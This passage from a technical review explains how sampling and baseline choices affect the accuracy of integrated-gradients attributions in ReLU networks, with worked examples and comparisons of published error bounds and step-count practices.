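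The general theory suggests the same rate. Xiang and Bornemann (2012), in *On the convergence rates of Gauss and Clenshaw-Curtis quadrature*, measure a function's regularity by a number s, which describes how fast the coefficients of its Chebyshev series decay. For s > 0, they give an error rate of n^(−s−1), though for the Gauss rule with s below 2 they have only numerical evidence. A function with a kink, such as |x|, has s = 1 and an error of order 1/n². The network's output along the path has kinks, but integrated gradients integrates its derivative, which has jumps. A jump corresponds to s = 0, which is just outside the class they cover, but extending the pattern gives 1/n. Themistoclakis, in *Some error bounds for Gauss–Jacobi quadrature rules*, covers functions with jumps directly, using an integral with respect to the function's own changes. For a step function, this integral is a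 sum over the jumps.

Two examples in Captum's documentation show the effect, because both are small ReLU networks whose exact attributions are easy to work out. The first is

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)),

with baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 1). The gradient changes from (0, 0) to (1, −1) at α = 0.5, and the exact attributions are (1.5, −0.5). Captum's result matches them with a completeness gap of about 0.00001. The accuracy comes from symmetry. An even number of Gauss–Legendre samples puts an interval edge exactly at 0.5, so the crossing doesn't move at all. With 51 samples, the middle one would land on the crossing, and with ReLU'(0) = 0 the attributions would be about (1.454, −0.485).

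The other example is ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) at the input (5, 2). The crossing that matters is at α = 1/3, and the exact attributions are 10/3 and −4/3. With 100 samples, Captum gives 3.3428 and −1.3371, as if the crossing were at about 0.3314. The completeness gap is 0.0057, almost 500 times the gap in the first example, even with twice as many samples. A trapezoid rule with 100 intervals would have a slightly smaller error for x₁, 0.0083 instead of 0.0095.

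Gauss–Legendre is more accurate than the simpler rules in some cases and less accurate in others. In the example with three ReLUs, the exact attributions are (0.5, 2). With six gradient samples, Gauss–Legendre gives about (0.53, 2.06) and the trapezoid rule gives (0.6, 2.2). With four samples, Gauss–Legendre gives about (0.35, 1.70), while the midpoint rule happens to be exact.

### Bounds that assume a smooth gradient

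Some published error bounds for integrated gradients assume that the gradient changes smoothly along the path. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, introduce RiemannOpt, a method for choosing sample points that minimise such a bound. For an integrand g sampled at points αⱼ, they use a Taylor expansion to estimate that the left sum's error is at most about

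½ Σⱼ |g'(αⱼ)| (αⱼ₊₁ − αⱼ)².

For a logit of a ReLU network, g is constant inside every region. If no sample lands on a crossing, g' is zero at every sample, so the bound is zero. But in the example with m = 5, the left sum's error is (−0.1, −0.4). The Taylor expansion misses this error because it uses only the behaviour of g near each sample, and the error comes entirely from changes in g between samples.

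Swain and Singhi tested their method on the image classifier InceptionV3, which they list among the networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur's exact method can't handle. But the standard InceptionV3 consists of convolutions, batch normalisation, ReLUs and pooling, so its logits are piecewise affine at inference and the problem applies to them in full. If the output is a softmax probability, g' is no longer zero inside a region, but the bound still leaves out the jumps.

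Their algorithm does better than the formula, because it never computes g' at a point. It divides the difference between neighbouring sampled gradients by the distance between the samples. On a ReLU network, this difference is the sum of all the jumps between the two samples. With equal spacing, the estimate becomes

(h/2) × |xᵢ − x'ᵢ| × Σⱼ |gᵢ(αⱼ₊₁) − gᵢ(αⱼ)|.

If no interval contains more than one jump, this estimate is half the worst-case bound for the left sum. In the example, the estimate is 0.6 for each feature, which is above the actual errors of 0.1 and 0.4. However, a single jump just after a sample would cause an error almost twice the estimate.

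Finite differences can therefore detect a lasting change in the gradient and locate it to within one interval. In InceptionV3, Swain and Singhi used 128 samples on each of 200 images and found that the gradient changed fastest near α = 0.1, where they think the image becomes bright enough for the network to recognise. But when the gradient changes and changes back between two samples, the finite difference is zero. In the two-layer example, the gradient entry for x₂ falls to −8 and returns to 0 between the samples at 0.4 and 0.6. The estimate for x₂ is 0.4, but the left sum's error is 0.8.

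Another bound uses a Lipschitz constant. Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, explain a classifier that predicts Parkinson's disease from genetic data and brain scans. Their paths consist of several straight pieces. For a right sum with m samples on a piece Δ, they bound the error in the total attribution by

L‖Δ‖²/(2m),

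where L is a Lipschitz constant for the gradient on that piece. A gradient that jumps has no such constant. Two points just before and just after a crossing have gradients that differ by J however close together they are, so the ratio of the change to the distance has no upper limit.

Niwarthana and colleagues state the bound only for Lipschitz gradients and acknowledge that they don't know the constants. Their network combines a squeeze-and-excitation model for the genetic data with a DenseNet for the scans. The standard versions of both contain ReLUs, and if their network does too, the bound may not apply on pieces where a ReLU switches. They also compare how much the gradient changes from one step to the next, reporting a variance of 0.87 along the straight line and 0.09 along their own path. This comparison is still meaningful for a ReLU network because it measures the net jump in the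 gradient between samples.

*Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) addresses a milder version of the problem in networks that take whole functions as inputs. When ReLUs put kinks in the integrand, the paper bounds the error using the maximum slope instead of high-order derivatives. This works because a function with kinks can still have a bounded slope. For integrated gradients on a ReLU network, the integrand is discontinuous, so the corresponding bound uses the total size of the jumps.

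Smoothness-based bounds apply to networks whose layers are all smooth, such as those built with GELU, SiLU or softplus. Once the step size h is small enough, the midpoint and trapezoid errors on these networks shrink in proportion to h², so doubling the number of samples cuts them to about a quarter. On a ReLU network, doubling the number of samples only halves the error bound.

Even for smooth networks, the bounds can be very loose. For example, a single softplus unit might have sharpness β = 100, weight 1 and an input that increases by 2 along the path. Its gradient rises from about 0 to about 1, mostly within a small fraction of the path, and its steepest slope with respect to α is 50. The Lipschitz bound for the left sum's error in the average gradient is therefore 25h. The total-variation bound is only h for any β, because the gradient rises by at most 1. *Explaining Explanations* proves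 a bound that grows with β² on the number of points needed for Integrated Hessians, a related method that attributes outputs to pairs of features. That method integrates second derivatives, whose peaks grow without limit as softplus approaches ReLU, while the first derivative approaches a step of fixed height.

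## How many sampling steps are enough in practice?

Most users of integrated gradients follow a rule of thumb instead of computing an error bound. They sample the gradient at 20 to 300 steps, add up the attributions and accept them if the sum is close to f(x) − f(x'). Swain and Singhi report that Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a tolerance of 5% and advised taking more steps if the completeness gap is larger.

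Later papers give different ranges. Sotoudeh and Thakur put the usual number of steps between 20 and 1,000. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) gives 50 to 300 and attributes that range to the original paper.

### Testing the rule against the exact sum

Sotoudeh and Thakur used the exact sum to test the rule. For every image in the CIFAR-10 test set, using three convolutional networks and a black baseline, they found a step count at which the attributions roughly added up, then compared those attributions with the exact ones.

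In a second experiment, they ignored the completeness gap and increased the number of samples until the attributions were within 5% of the exact values. To rule out counts that met this threshold by chance, they also required the error to stay below 5% for up to five more samples.

| Network | Mean error under the usual rule | Left-sum samples for 5% | Right-sum samples for 5% | Trapezoid samples for 5% |
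|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24.95% | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 24.05% | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Big | 45.34% | 269 | 278 | 223 |

The sample counts are averages that exclude images needing more than 1,000 samples. The trapezoid rule reduced the number of samples by 20–40% per image on average, so Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend it over the left sum, even though it did worse on some images.

They don't report how many steps the usual rule led to. If the error shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of steps, the figures in the table imply about 27 steps for the small network, 31 for the medium one and 30 for the big one. This estimate is rough because the second experiment excluded some images. It suggests that attributions satisfied the rule with step counts near the bottom of the usual range, although a 5% error required five to nine times as many steps.

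Under the same assumption, the left sum would need as many gradients as the exact sum to reach an error of about 0.3% on the small network, 0.2% on the medium one and 0.1% on the big one. If a larger error is acceptable, sampling needs fewer gradients, and the exact sum is mainly useful for finding out how many samples are enough.

### What the percentages measure

Sotoudeh and Thakur report "relative error" but give no formula for it, and different formulas can give quite different values. In the earlier example with three ReLUs, the exact attributions were (0.5, 2) and the five-sample midpoint rule gave (0, 1.6). The relative errors for the two features are 100% and 20%, which average to 60%. Dividing the total absolute error, 0.9, by the total size of the exact attributions, 2.5, gives 36%. Using Euclidean lengths instead gives 31%.

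Averaging relative error over features is also a problem with a black baseline, because every black pixel has an exact attribution of zero, which makes its relative error undefined. So a 25% error in the table doesn't mean that a typical pixel is off by 25%.

The step counts may not carry over to other networks either. They come from three networks, using 32 × 32 pixel images and a single baseline. The big network needed nearly twice as many steps on average as the small one, and all the averages understate the number of steps needed because they exclude the hardest images.

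There is some evidence that larger networks need more steps. Swain and Singhi tested InceptionV3 on full-size photographs and found that the total attribution was still off by 6.6% with 128 equally spaced samples. The errors for individual pixels could be much larger.

### Why a small completeness gap proves little

The usual rule checks only the sum of the attributions, where errors of opposite sign cancel. Consider

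f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 0.3) − ReLU(x₂ − 0.3)

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Both units turn on at α = 0.3, so the exact attributions are (0.7, −0.7). A left sum with two samples takes the gradient at 0 and 0.5, which gives (0.5, −0.5). Each attribution is off by 29%, yet the completeness gap is zero. Even a single sample at the baseline would pass the check, with attributions of (0, 0).

In this example the output is the same at the baseline and the input, but the check can also miss errors when the two outputs differ. The earlier two-layer network had exact attributions of (3, 0). With four samples, the midpoint rule gives (2, 1) if the software sets ReLU'(0) = 0. The total is still 3, but the second feature gets a third of the credit when it should get none. The samples miss two neighbouring stretches of the path, one where the output rises by 2 and one where it falls by 2. With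 eight samples the attributions are (4, 1), which add up to 5 instead of 3, so the check would detect the error.

Raising the step count until the total is close enough to its correct value makes such chance matches more likely. As the step count changes, samples shift across crossing points and the total can move towards and away from the correct value, but the search stops the first time it comes close enough.

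In July 2026, Feng and colleagues published a theorem that might seem to support the rule. They prove that the completeness gap of a Riemann sum equals its quadrature error (the error of the numerical integration), and they use this to justify the gap as a measure of sampling error. They state the theorem for continuously differentiable functions, but the same calculation works for a ReLU network on any path that crosses region boundaries without running along them.

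However, the theorem concerns only the quadrature error in integrating the output's slope along the path. That slope is the sum of all features' contributions, so this error is the sum of the errors in the features' separate integrals. In the first example the slope is zero everywhere, so any number of samples integrates it exactly.

A jump J in the gradient at a misplaced crossing changes each feature's attribution in proportion to (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)Jᵢ, but it changes the total only in proportion to the sum of these terms, which can partly cancel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. If the terms all had the same size and random signs, their sum would typically be about one seventieth of the sum of their absolute values. Gradients at neighbouring pixels are often related, so real errors may cancel less. Still, with thousands of inputs, the gap can be small even when the attribution errors are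 large.

A large error in the total proves that the attributions are inaccurate, but a small one doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. As Swain and Singhi note, the triangle inequality makes the error in the total a lower bound on the true error.

### Choosing a tolerance for the gap

A tolerance of 5% of f(x) − f(x') is impossible to apply when the outputs at the two ends of the path are equal, and very strict when they are close. An experiment on language models shows that an absolute tolerance can instead be too loose when the outputs are close.

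In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) attribute a model's uncertainty about an answer to the words of a question. They measure uncertainty from 0 to 1 and aim for an average gap of at most 0.01. In one test case the difference to explain was only 0.00264, so attributions adding up to zero, or even to a negative number, would have met that tolerance. The actual gap was about 0.00001, which means the attributions did account for the difference.

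### When only the ranking matters

Many explanations use attributions only to rank features, and a ranking can be stable even when the values are inaccurate. Achara and colleagues tested this on four artificial medical questions by comparing the results of Expected Gradients for different numbers of samples. Expected Gradients averages over randomly chosen baselines as well as random points on the paths.

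| Baseline | Rank correlation | Difference between attribution vectors | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other questions from the training data | 0.995 | 16% | 0.065 |
| Same question without the key test result | 1.000 | 4% | 0.014 |
| All word vectors set to zero | 0.984 | 34% | 0.643 |

Each entry is the median over the four questions. With the zero baseline, the attributions changed by a third and their total was badly wrong, but their ranking barely changed.

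Language models of this kind contain attention, so there was no exact segment sum to compare against. The rank correlations show only that two approximations agree, and both can give the same wrong ranking if they miss the same part of the path.

Feng and colleagues compared ordinary integrated gradients, using 50 integration points, with an exact method on the same polynomial networks. They tested how the prediction changed when they scrambled either the highest-ranked nodes of a graph or all the others, and the two methods scored nearly identically. Fifty points were therefore enough for this test on those networks. The gradients of polynomial networks vary smoothly along the path, however, so the result may not apply to networks with ReLUs.

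### Placing the samples unevenly

Samples are most useful where the gradient changes, so spacing them unevenly could give the same accuracy with fewer samples. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggested using the exact sum to design such schemes, but the methods below don't use it.

Swain and Singhi's RiemannOpt chooses the sample points once for each network, from its 200 test paths, and uses the same points for every later image. This preparation takes about as much computation as attributions for 200 images. They checked several individual images and found that each would have led to roughly the same points.

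The method was tested on about 40,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the error in the total for ordinary integrated gradients and for Blur IG, a variant whose path starts from a blurred version of the image and gradually sharpens it.

| Method | 16 samples | 32 samples | 64 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, equal spacing | 70.8% | 37.4% | 16.6% | 6.6% |
| Integrated gradients, RiemannOpt | 40.4% | 22.3% | 12.3% | 6.5% |
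| Blur IG, equal spacing | 88.6% | 55.4% | 26.8% | 11.4% |
| Blur IG, RiemannOpt | 26.9% | 12.3% | 5.8% | 4.1% |

Swain and Singhi claim that choosing the sample points can reduce the number needed by up to a factor of four. Blur IG achieves this, with 16 chosen samples doing as well as 64 equally spaced ones. For ordinary integrated gradients the reduction is less than a factor of two, since 16 chosen samples do slightly worse than 32 equally spaced ones. At 128 samples the benefit has almost disappeared.

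These figures compare the sum of the attributions with f(x) − f(x'), so they have the same weakness as the usual rule. Even so, 50 equally spaced samples seem too few for InceptionV3, since interpolating between the columns gives an error of about 22% in the sum alone.

*Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) places the samples separately for each image. The method first runs the network without gradients at evenly spaced points on the path to see where the output rises, then gives each interval gradient samples in proportion to its rise. In one example, 31 of 50 samples went to the first fifth of the path, where the logit rose from 0 to 7.2.

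Walker and colleagues use adaptive sampling in a modified attribution method that weights each gradient by the slope of the output. For that method, they found that 50 adaptive samples produced attributions as good as 600 evenly spaced ones. Their reference value was itself an approximation, computed as an evenly spaced sum with many more steps.

Adaptive sampling reportedly has only a minor benefit for ordinary integrated gradients. On the image classifier ResNet101, it raised the insertion score from 0.513 to 0.532 and lowered the deletion score from 0.167 to 0.146. These scores track the classifier's confidence as the highest-ranked pixels are added to a blurred image or removed from the original. They test the pixel ranking, not the numerical error.

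Following the output is also risky for ordinary integrated gradients. In the example with two cancelling units, the output never rises, so the method has no basis for placing samples. The published pseudocode also assigns a negative number of samples, in effect none, to intervals where the output falls. In the earlier example with three ReLUs, the output falls between α = 0.25 and α = 0.5. Skipping that segment would give attributions of (1, 2) instead of (0.5, 2), however accurate the rest of the calculation was.

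Achara and colleagues (2026) save computation another way, using more samples only for difficult baselines. For one question, they averaged integrated gradients over 128 baselines, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. This took 73,216 gradient evaluations, 28% of the number needed to use 2,048 points throughout. The average gap was 0.004 and the largest was 0.025. They didn't run the calculation with 2,048 points for every baseline, so the accuracy lost is unknown.

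### Step counts in recent papers

Published step counts vary widely. Arora and colleagues used 10 steps for a language model in 2026. Feng and colleagues used 50. Walker and colleagues also used 50, which they call a common choice, when they ran Captum's implementation on ResNet classifiers. Hoarau and colleagues say 50 to 300 steps are enough for a reliable approximation when tracing a classifier's internal features back to pixels.

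The highest counts, 512 and 2,048, come from Achara and colleagues, who raised the number of points after their first calculations failed their accuracy checks. They needed this many points even though their network was smooth, which suggests that ReLU kinks are not the only reason to distrust a low default.

### A procedure for choosing the number of steps

For a ReLU network, the measurements above support the following procedure.

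1. Count the segments on a few dozen typical paths before computing any gradients. If one gradient per segment is affordable, use the exact sum. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend this for small networks, where it often takes only a few seconds.

2. If the exact sum is too expensive for routine use, compute it for a sample of inputs and measure the error of the trapezoid rule at several step counts. Choose a count that keeps the error within the tolerance for nearly all of the inputs, for example 95%. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest using the average number of samples needed, but an average can leave many inputs above the tolerance.

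3. If even a few exact sums are out of reach, start with about 300 steps and compare the attributions with those from a different step count. Compare the values as well as the ranking. For integrated gradients, Achara and colleagues require a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between the two attribution vectors and a difference of at most 10% of the vector's length. They present these limits as working choices, not guarantees.

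4. Avoid simply doubling the number of steps in a left sum, because the new samples include all the old ones. In the example with two cancelling units, two samples and four samples both give (0.5, −0.5), so the comparison suggests that a 29% error is no error at all. Three samples give about (0.67, −0.67) and reveal the problem. The midpoint rule uses entirely new points when the count doubles.

5. Check the completeness gap for every input, since this needs only the outputs at the two ends of the path. If the gap is too large, add steps. If it is small, rely on the comparisons in steps 2 and 3 to judge the individual attributions.

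6. When averaging over several baselines, check the gap for each baseline before averaging. Otherwise a positive gap for one baseline can cancel a negative gap for another.

7. Use 32-bit arithmetic if memory allows. One of Achara and colleagues' calculations on the language model Llama 2 produced infinite or undefined values in a 16-bit format.

8. Publish the integration rule, the number of steps, the formula for the error and the share of inputs that exceeded the tolerance.

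## How does the baseline decide which regions the path visits?

The baseline affects the integral in two ways. It fixes where the path starts, and therefore which regions the path visits and how much of the path lies in each. It also sets the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ that multiplies each feature's average gradient. Adding sampling steps brings a Riemann sum closer to the integral for a given baseline, but doesn't remove this dependence.

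### Two effects of one choice

The earlier network with three ReLUs shows both effects:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) − ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) + 4·ReLU(x₂ − 0.75).

The table gives the exact attributions at the input (2, 1) for four baselines.

| Baseline | Change in each feature | Regions visited | Average gradient | Attributions | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 4 | (0.25, 2) | (0.5, 2) | 2.5 |
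| (0, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) | 4 | (0.45, 3.2) | (0.9, 1.6) | 2.5 |
| (3, 0) | (−1, 1) | 2 | (1, 3) | (−1, 3) | 2 |
| (1.9, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.1) | 1 | (1, 6) | (0.1, 0.6) | 0.7 |

From the baseline (3, 0), the first two units stay on along the whole path and the third turns on at α = 0.75. The gradient is (1, 2) before that point and (1, 6) after it. The average gradient for x₁ is positive, but its attribution is negative because x₁ falls from 3 to 2. The negative attribution means that this decrease lowered the output, not that raising x₁ would lower it.

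In the first two rows, x₁ goes from 0 to 2, the output goes from 0 to 2.5, and the path visits the same four regions in the same order. Starting x₂ at 0.5 instead of 0 moves the second crossing from α = 0.5 to 0.4 and the third from 0.75 to 0.5. A smaller share of the path then lies where increasing x₁ lowers the output, so the attribution to x₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) describes baselines with f(x') = 0 as a common choice, because the attributions then sum to the output itself. In this network, every point in the region where all three ReLUs are off meets this condition, but the first two rows show that two such points can give different attributions.

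### When the path stays in one region

Regions are convex, so if the baseline and the input are in the same region, the whole path lies in it. Integrated gradients then equals the gradient at the input times (x − x'), as in the last row of the table.

A baseline very close to the input brings back the saturation problem that integrated gradients was meant to solve. For the one-unit network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with input 2, the baseline 1.5 gives an attribution of zero because the whole path lies in the flat region x > 1. Completeness still holds, because the output is 1 at both points.

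As noted earlier, integrated gradients also equals gradient times input in a network without biases if the baseline is zero, unless the path runs along a boundary. Hesse and colleagues prove a more general result for homogeneous functions, which satisfy f(αx) = αᵏf(x) for every positive α and some fixed degree k of at least 1. The gradient of such a function at αx is αᵏ⁻¹ times its gradient at x, as Hesse and colleagues show in their supplement. With a zero baseline, this gives

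IGᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) × ∫₀¹ αᵏ⁻¹ dα = (1/k) × xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x).

A ReLU network without biases has degree 1, so the factor 1/k equals 1. The square of such a network's output has degree 2, so its attributions are half its gradient times the input.

To test this, Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers with and without bias terms on ImageNet. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label was among the five highest-scoring labels. They also measured the average relative difference between gradient times input and a numerical approximation of integrated gradients.

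| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Attribution difference with biases | Attribution difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. In the ordinary networks, gradient times input was a poor substitute for integrated gradients.

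Hesse and colleagues attribute the small remaining differences to numerical integration. In exact arithmetic, only a sample at the baseline can cause such an error, because every ReLU's input is zero there and software usually sets a ReLU's slope at zero to 0. In a left sum with 128 steps, that sample would make every attribution 0.8% too small.

The shortcut has drawbacks. A network without biases must return zero for a zero input, and zero is the only baseline for which a single gradient is always enough. Hesse and colleagues warn that this baseline tends to give low attributions to features with values near zero, which can be misleading. In networks with batch normalisation, removing the biases from the other layers is not enough, because the stored means and shifts also add constants.

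### How biases place the crossings

For a network with biases, write f(x; b), where b stands for the biases of all layers together. Taking a positive factor α out of each layer in turn gives

f(αx; b) = α f(x; b/α).

Moving an input halfway to the zero vector has the same effect as doubling every bias and halving the output. Very close to zero, the biases outweigh the input and determine which units are on. If no ReLU's input is exactly zero at the baseline, all paths from the baseline start in the same region, with the same gradient, whichever image they lead to.

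Points on a path from the zero vector are lower-contrast copies of the input, and Hesse and colleagues tested how networks classify such copies. The ordinary AlexNet's accuracy dropped sharply as they reduced the contrast. The accuracy of AlexNet without biases did not change, because all its logits shrink by the same factor and keep their order.

Multiplying every bias by a positive number c moves a crossing at α to cα, by the same scaling rule. Crossings therefore cluster near the baseline when the biases are small, as in the untrained networks described earlier.

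Halving the three biases in the running example moves the crossings from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 to 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375. With baseline (0, 0), the attributions change from (0.5, 2) to (1.25, 4). Gradient times input is (2, 6) in both cases, so the gap between it and the attributions halves from (1.5, 4) to (0.75, 2). This happens because each gradient jump contributes to the gap in proportion to the α at which it occurs. In other networks, shrinking the biases can also move crossings from beyond the input onto the path.

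In a network with no biases, the logit changes in proportion to α all the way to the input, so small biases do not by themselves cause saturation. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, observed a different pattern in the image classifier Inception V4. Its output for the correct class rose at small α and then flattened, with the largest gradients near the baseline. The softmax can cause this flattening if the output is a probability, but if it is a logit, later jumps in its slope must cancel the initial slope.

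All these scaling results assume that the baseline is the zero vector after preprocessing, and a black image usually is not. Preprocessing for ImageNet networks commonly subtracts each colour channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. A black pixel then becomes about (−2.12, −2.04, −1.80), and the zero vector corresponds to an image filled with the average colour.

With a general baseline, the input to a first-layer unit with weights w and bias b crosses zero at

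α = −(w·x' + b) / w·(x − x').

The term w·x' acts as an additional bias, so the path from a black image can cross many region boundaries even in a network with no biases. In that case, gradient times input need not match integrated gradients.

### How far a crossing moves when an endpoint moves

Suppose the path crosses a flat piece of a boundary that lies in the hyperplane n·p = c. The crossing point αₖ satisfies

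n·(x' + αₖ(x − x')) = c.

Differentiating with respect to one coordinate of the input, and then one coordinate of the baseline, gives

∂αₖ/∂xⱼ = −αₖ nⱼ / n·(x − x')

∂αₖ/∂x'ⱼ = −(1 − αₖ) nⱼ / n·(x − x').

Moving the baseline affects crossings near the baseline most, and moving the input affects those near the input most. The derivatives of a crossing's position with respect to the baseline and the input both become very large if the path is almost parallel to the boundary. In the limiting case where the path lies inside the boundary, the attributions can jump.

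Substituting the first derivative into the formula with gradient jumps shows how the attributions respond to a change in the input:

∂IGᵢ/∂xⱼ = [average gradient for i, if i = j] + (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) Σₖ αₖ Jₖᵢ nₖⱼ / nₖ·(x − x').

The bracket is zero if i and j differ. In the running example with baseline (0, 0), only the boundary x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 links the attribution of x₁ to the value of x₂. This boundary has αₖ = 0.5, jump (2, 2) and normal (1, 1), and n·(x − x') is 3. So ∂IG₁/∂x₂ = 2 × 0.5 × 2 × 1/3 = 2/3. Raising x₂ turns the boundary's unit on earlier, so x₁ raises the output over more of the path.

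Huang and Kong (2022) claim in *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients* that these cross terms are always zero in ReLU networks. They move the derivative inside the integral and drop the second derivatives of f, and a footnote defines ReLU networks as networks whose second derivatives are zero. The second derivatives are zero inside each region, but the proof leaves out the jumps in the gradient between regions and so treats the crossing points as fixed.

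Completeness requires the derivatives of all the attributions with respect to xⱼ to add up to ∂f/∂xⱼ at the input. The full formula gives 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 for x₁ and 2/3 + 16/3 = 6 for x₂, which matches the gradient (1, 6). Huang and Kong's version gives only the average gradient, (0.25, 2). If their claim were true, the gradient at any input would equal its average over the path, and integrated gradients would always equal gradient times (x − x').

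Huang and Kong's own measurements also conflict with the claim. With a black baseline, the attribution of any pixel value above zero has the same sign as its average gradient. If the claim were true, the attributions would therefore have the same signs as the gradient at the input, apart from black pixels and numerical error. On ResNet50, they found that only 68% of the signs matched on average. They use the claim to motivate an attack that changes an image according to the signs of its attributions, but the success rates they measured do not depend on the proof.

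*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) warns that small changes to an input can substantially change its integrated gradients. For ReLU networks, the derivative formula shows that one cause is large gradient jumps at boundaries that the path crosses at a shallow angle.

### Constant, blurred and noisy baselines

With a black baseline, the usual choice for images, the path passes through darkened copies of the photograph. Sturmfels and colleagues object that black pixels get zero attribution even when they belong to the object, and any other constant colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour.

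They also show that zero can be a meaningful value. Suppose a medical model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A zero baseline would give no attribution to a patient's blood sugar of 0, even though that value is fatal.

Lundstrom and colleagues mention a TensorFlow tutorial that averages the attributions from a black and a white baseline. This helps only if the average gradients on the two paths differ. If a pixel has value xᵢ between 0 and 1 and the same average gradient w on both paths, its attribution is

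½[w(xᵢ − 0) + w(xᵢ − 1)] = w(xᵢ − ½).

Black and white pixels now receive attributions, but mid-grey pixels do not.

Sturmfels and colleagues also consider a maximum-distance baseline, which sets each pixel to whichever end of its range is further from its current value, so every pixel changes by at least half its range along the path. However, this baseline resembles a negative of the photograph and so contains a lot of information about it, which makes it a poor model of absence.

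A blurred copy of the photograph removes fine detail but keeps the overall layout and colours. All the images on the path share that layout, so the path need not pass through regions that contain only dark or empty images. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that this baseline favours fine detail. A pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when the image is blurred, so its factor is close to zero.

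A random noise baseline doesn't favour any one colour or fine detail. With uniform noise, each pixel starts at a random value in its valid range. Some pixels start close to their values in the input by chance and receive almost no attribution, so Sturmfels and colleagues suggest averaging the attributions over many noise images.

Another option is to create baselines by adding Gaussian noise to the input, then average the attributions over them. If the noise is so small that every baseline stays in the input's region, each feature's attribution is its gradient times the difference between its original and noisy values. These differences average to zero, so the attributions do too, however strongly the output depends on the feature. The average can be non-zero only if some paths cross into other regions.

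With larger noise, the sign of the average attribution can be misleading. For f(x) = ReLU(x) at x = 1, with baselines 1 + ε where ε has standard deviation 1, the average output at the baselines is about 1.083, because ReLU sets negative values to zero. By completeness, the average attribution is about 1 − 1.083 = −0.083, although raising x never lowers the output. Sturmfels and colleagues keep the noisy pixels within their valid range, which changes the exact numbers.

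### Baselines near the decision boundary

A baseline can also depend on the network. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta propose a point on the decision boundary between two classes. For a classifier that compares two logits, their difference is zero at such a point, so the attributions for that difference sum to its value at the input.

The nearest such point is a natural choice, but it can make the attributions one-sided. Let m be the positive margin at the input and g its gradient. If the nearest point of the decision boundary lies in the same region as the input, it is x − m g/‖g‖², and the attributions are

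IGᵢ = m gᵢ² / ‖g‖².

None of the attributions can be negative, so no feature can count against the decision. The attributions depend on the input only through its region's gradient and the size of the margin.

Suppose the running example chooses one class when f is above 1.8 and another when it is below. The margin at (2, 1) is 0.7, and the nearest point on the decision boundary is about (1.981, 0.886). Using that point as the baseline gives attributions of about (0.019, 0.681). The baseline (1.9, 0.9) is also on the decision boundary and in the same region, but it gives attributions of (0.1, 0.6). Requiring the baseline to lie on the decision boundary therefore does not determine the attributions.

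In *IG²*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) search for a baseline beyond the input's immediate surroundings. They choose a reference image from another class and repeatedly adjust the input so that the network's penultimate-layer activations move closer to those of the reference. The final adjusted input becomes the baseline, and the steps of the search form a generally curved path. Zhuo and Ge argue that a useful baseline should depend on both the network and the input. In their example of a Doberman, attributions computed with a black baseline omit the dog's black fur and highlight the white background.

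This baseline depends on choices such as the reference image, step size and number of steps, and also on the network's hidden layers. Two networks that compute the same function can have different penultimate-layer activations, which can lead to different baselines and different attributions. Implementation invariance holds for a fixed path and baseline, but not necessarily for the whole procedure.

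### Averaging over training examples

Erion and colleagues proposed Expected Gradients, which averages attributions over baselines drawn at random from the training data. According to Lundstrom and colleagues, they chose these baselines because a black or white image is unlike the data the network was trained on. The averaged attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines.

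Averaging the attributions from different baselines is different from using the average baseline. In the running example, the attributions from the baselines (0, 0) and (3, 0) average to (−0.25, 2.5). Their midpoint, (1.5, 0), gives (0.5, 3) because the path from there visits different regions. The average also hides that the attribution to x₁ is 0.5 from one baseline and −1 from the other.

Even when both endpoints are real photographs, the images between them may be unrealistic. Halfway along the path, the network receives a blend of the two photographs, and Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge that such blends do not generally belong to the training distribution. The middle of the path may therefore still pass through regions that contain no training images.

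*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) argues that Expected Gradients often gives too much importance to irrelevant background. This may be because its baselines are random training images, which usually differ from the input almost everywhere. Each pixel's attribution is its difference from the baseline times its average gradient, so background pixels have large differences and receive an attribution whenever their average gradient is non-zero.

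Exact averaging also takes a lot of computation. At about 14,000 segments per path, as on the big CIFAR-10 network, 100 baselines would require roughly 1.4 million gradients. Expected Gradients instead usually takes one random point on each path. Its sampling error comes partly from differences between baselines and partly from the random position on each path. Computing the exact sum for each chosen baseline would remove only the error from the random position.

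### Evidence on which baseline works best

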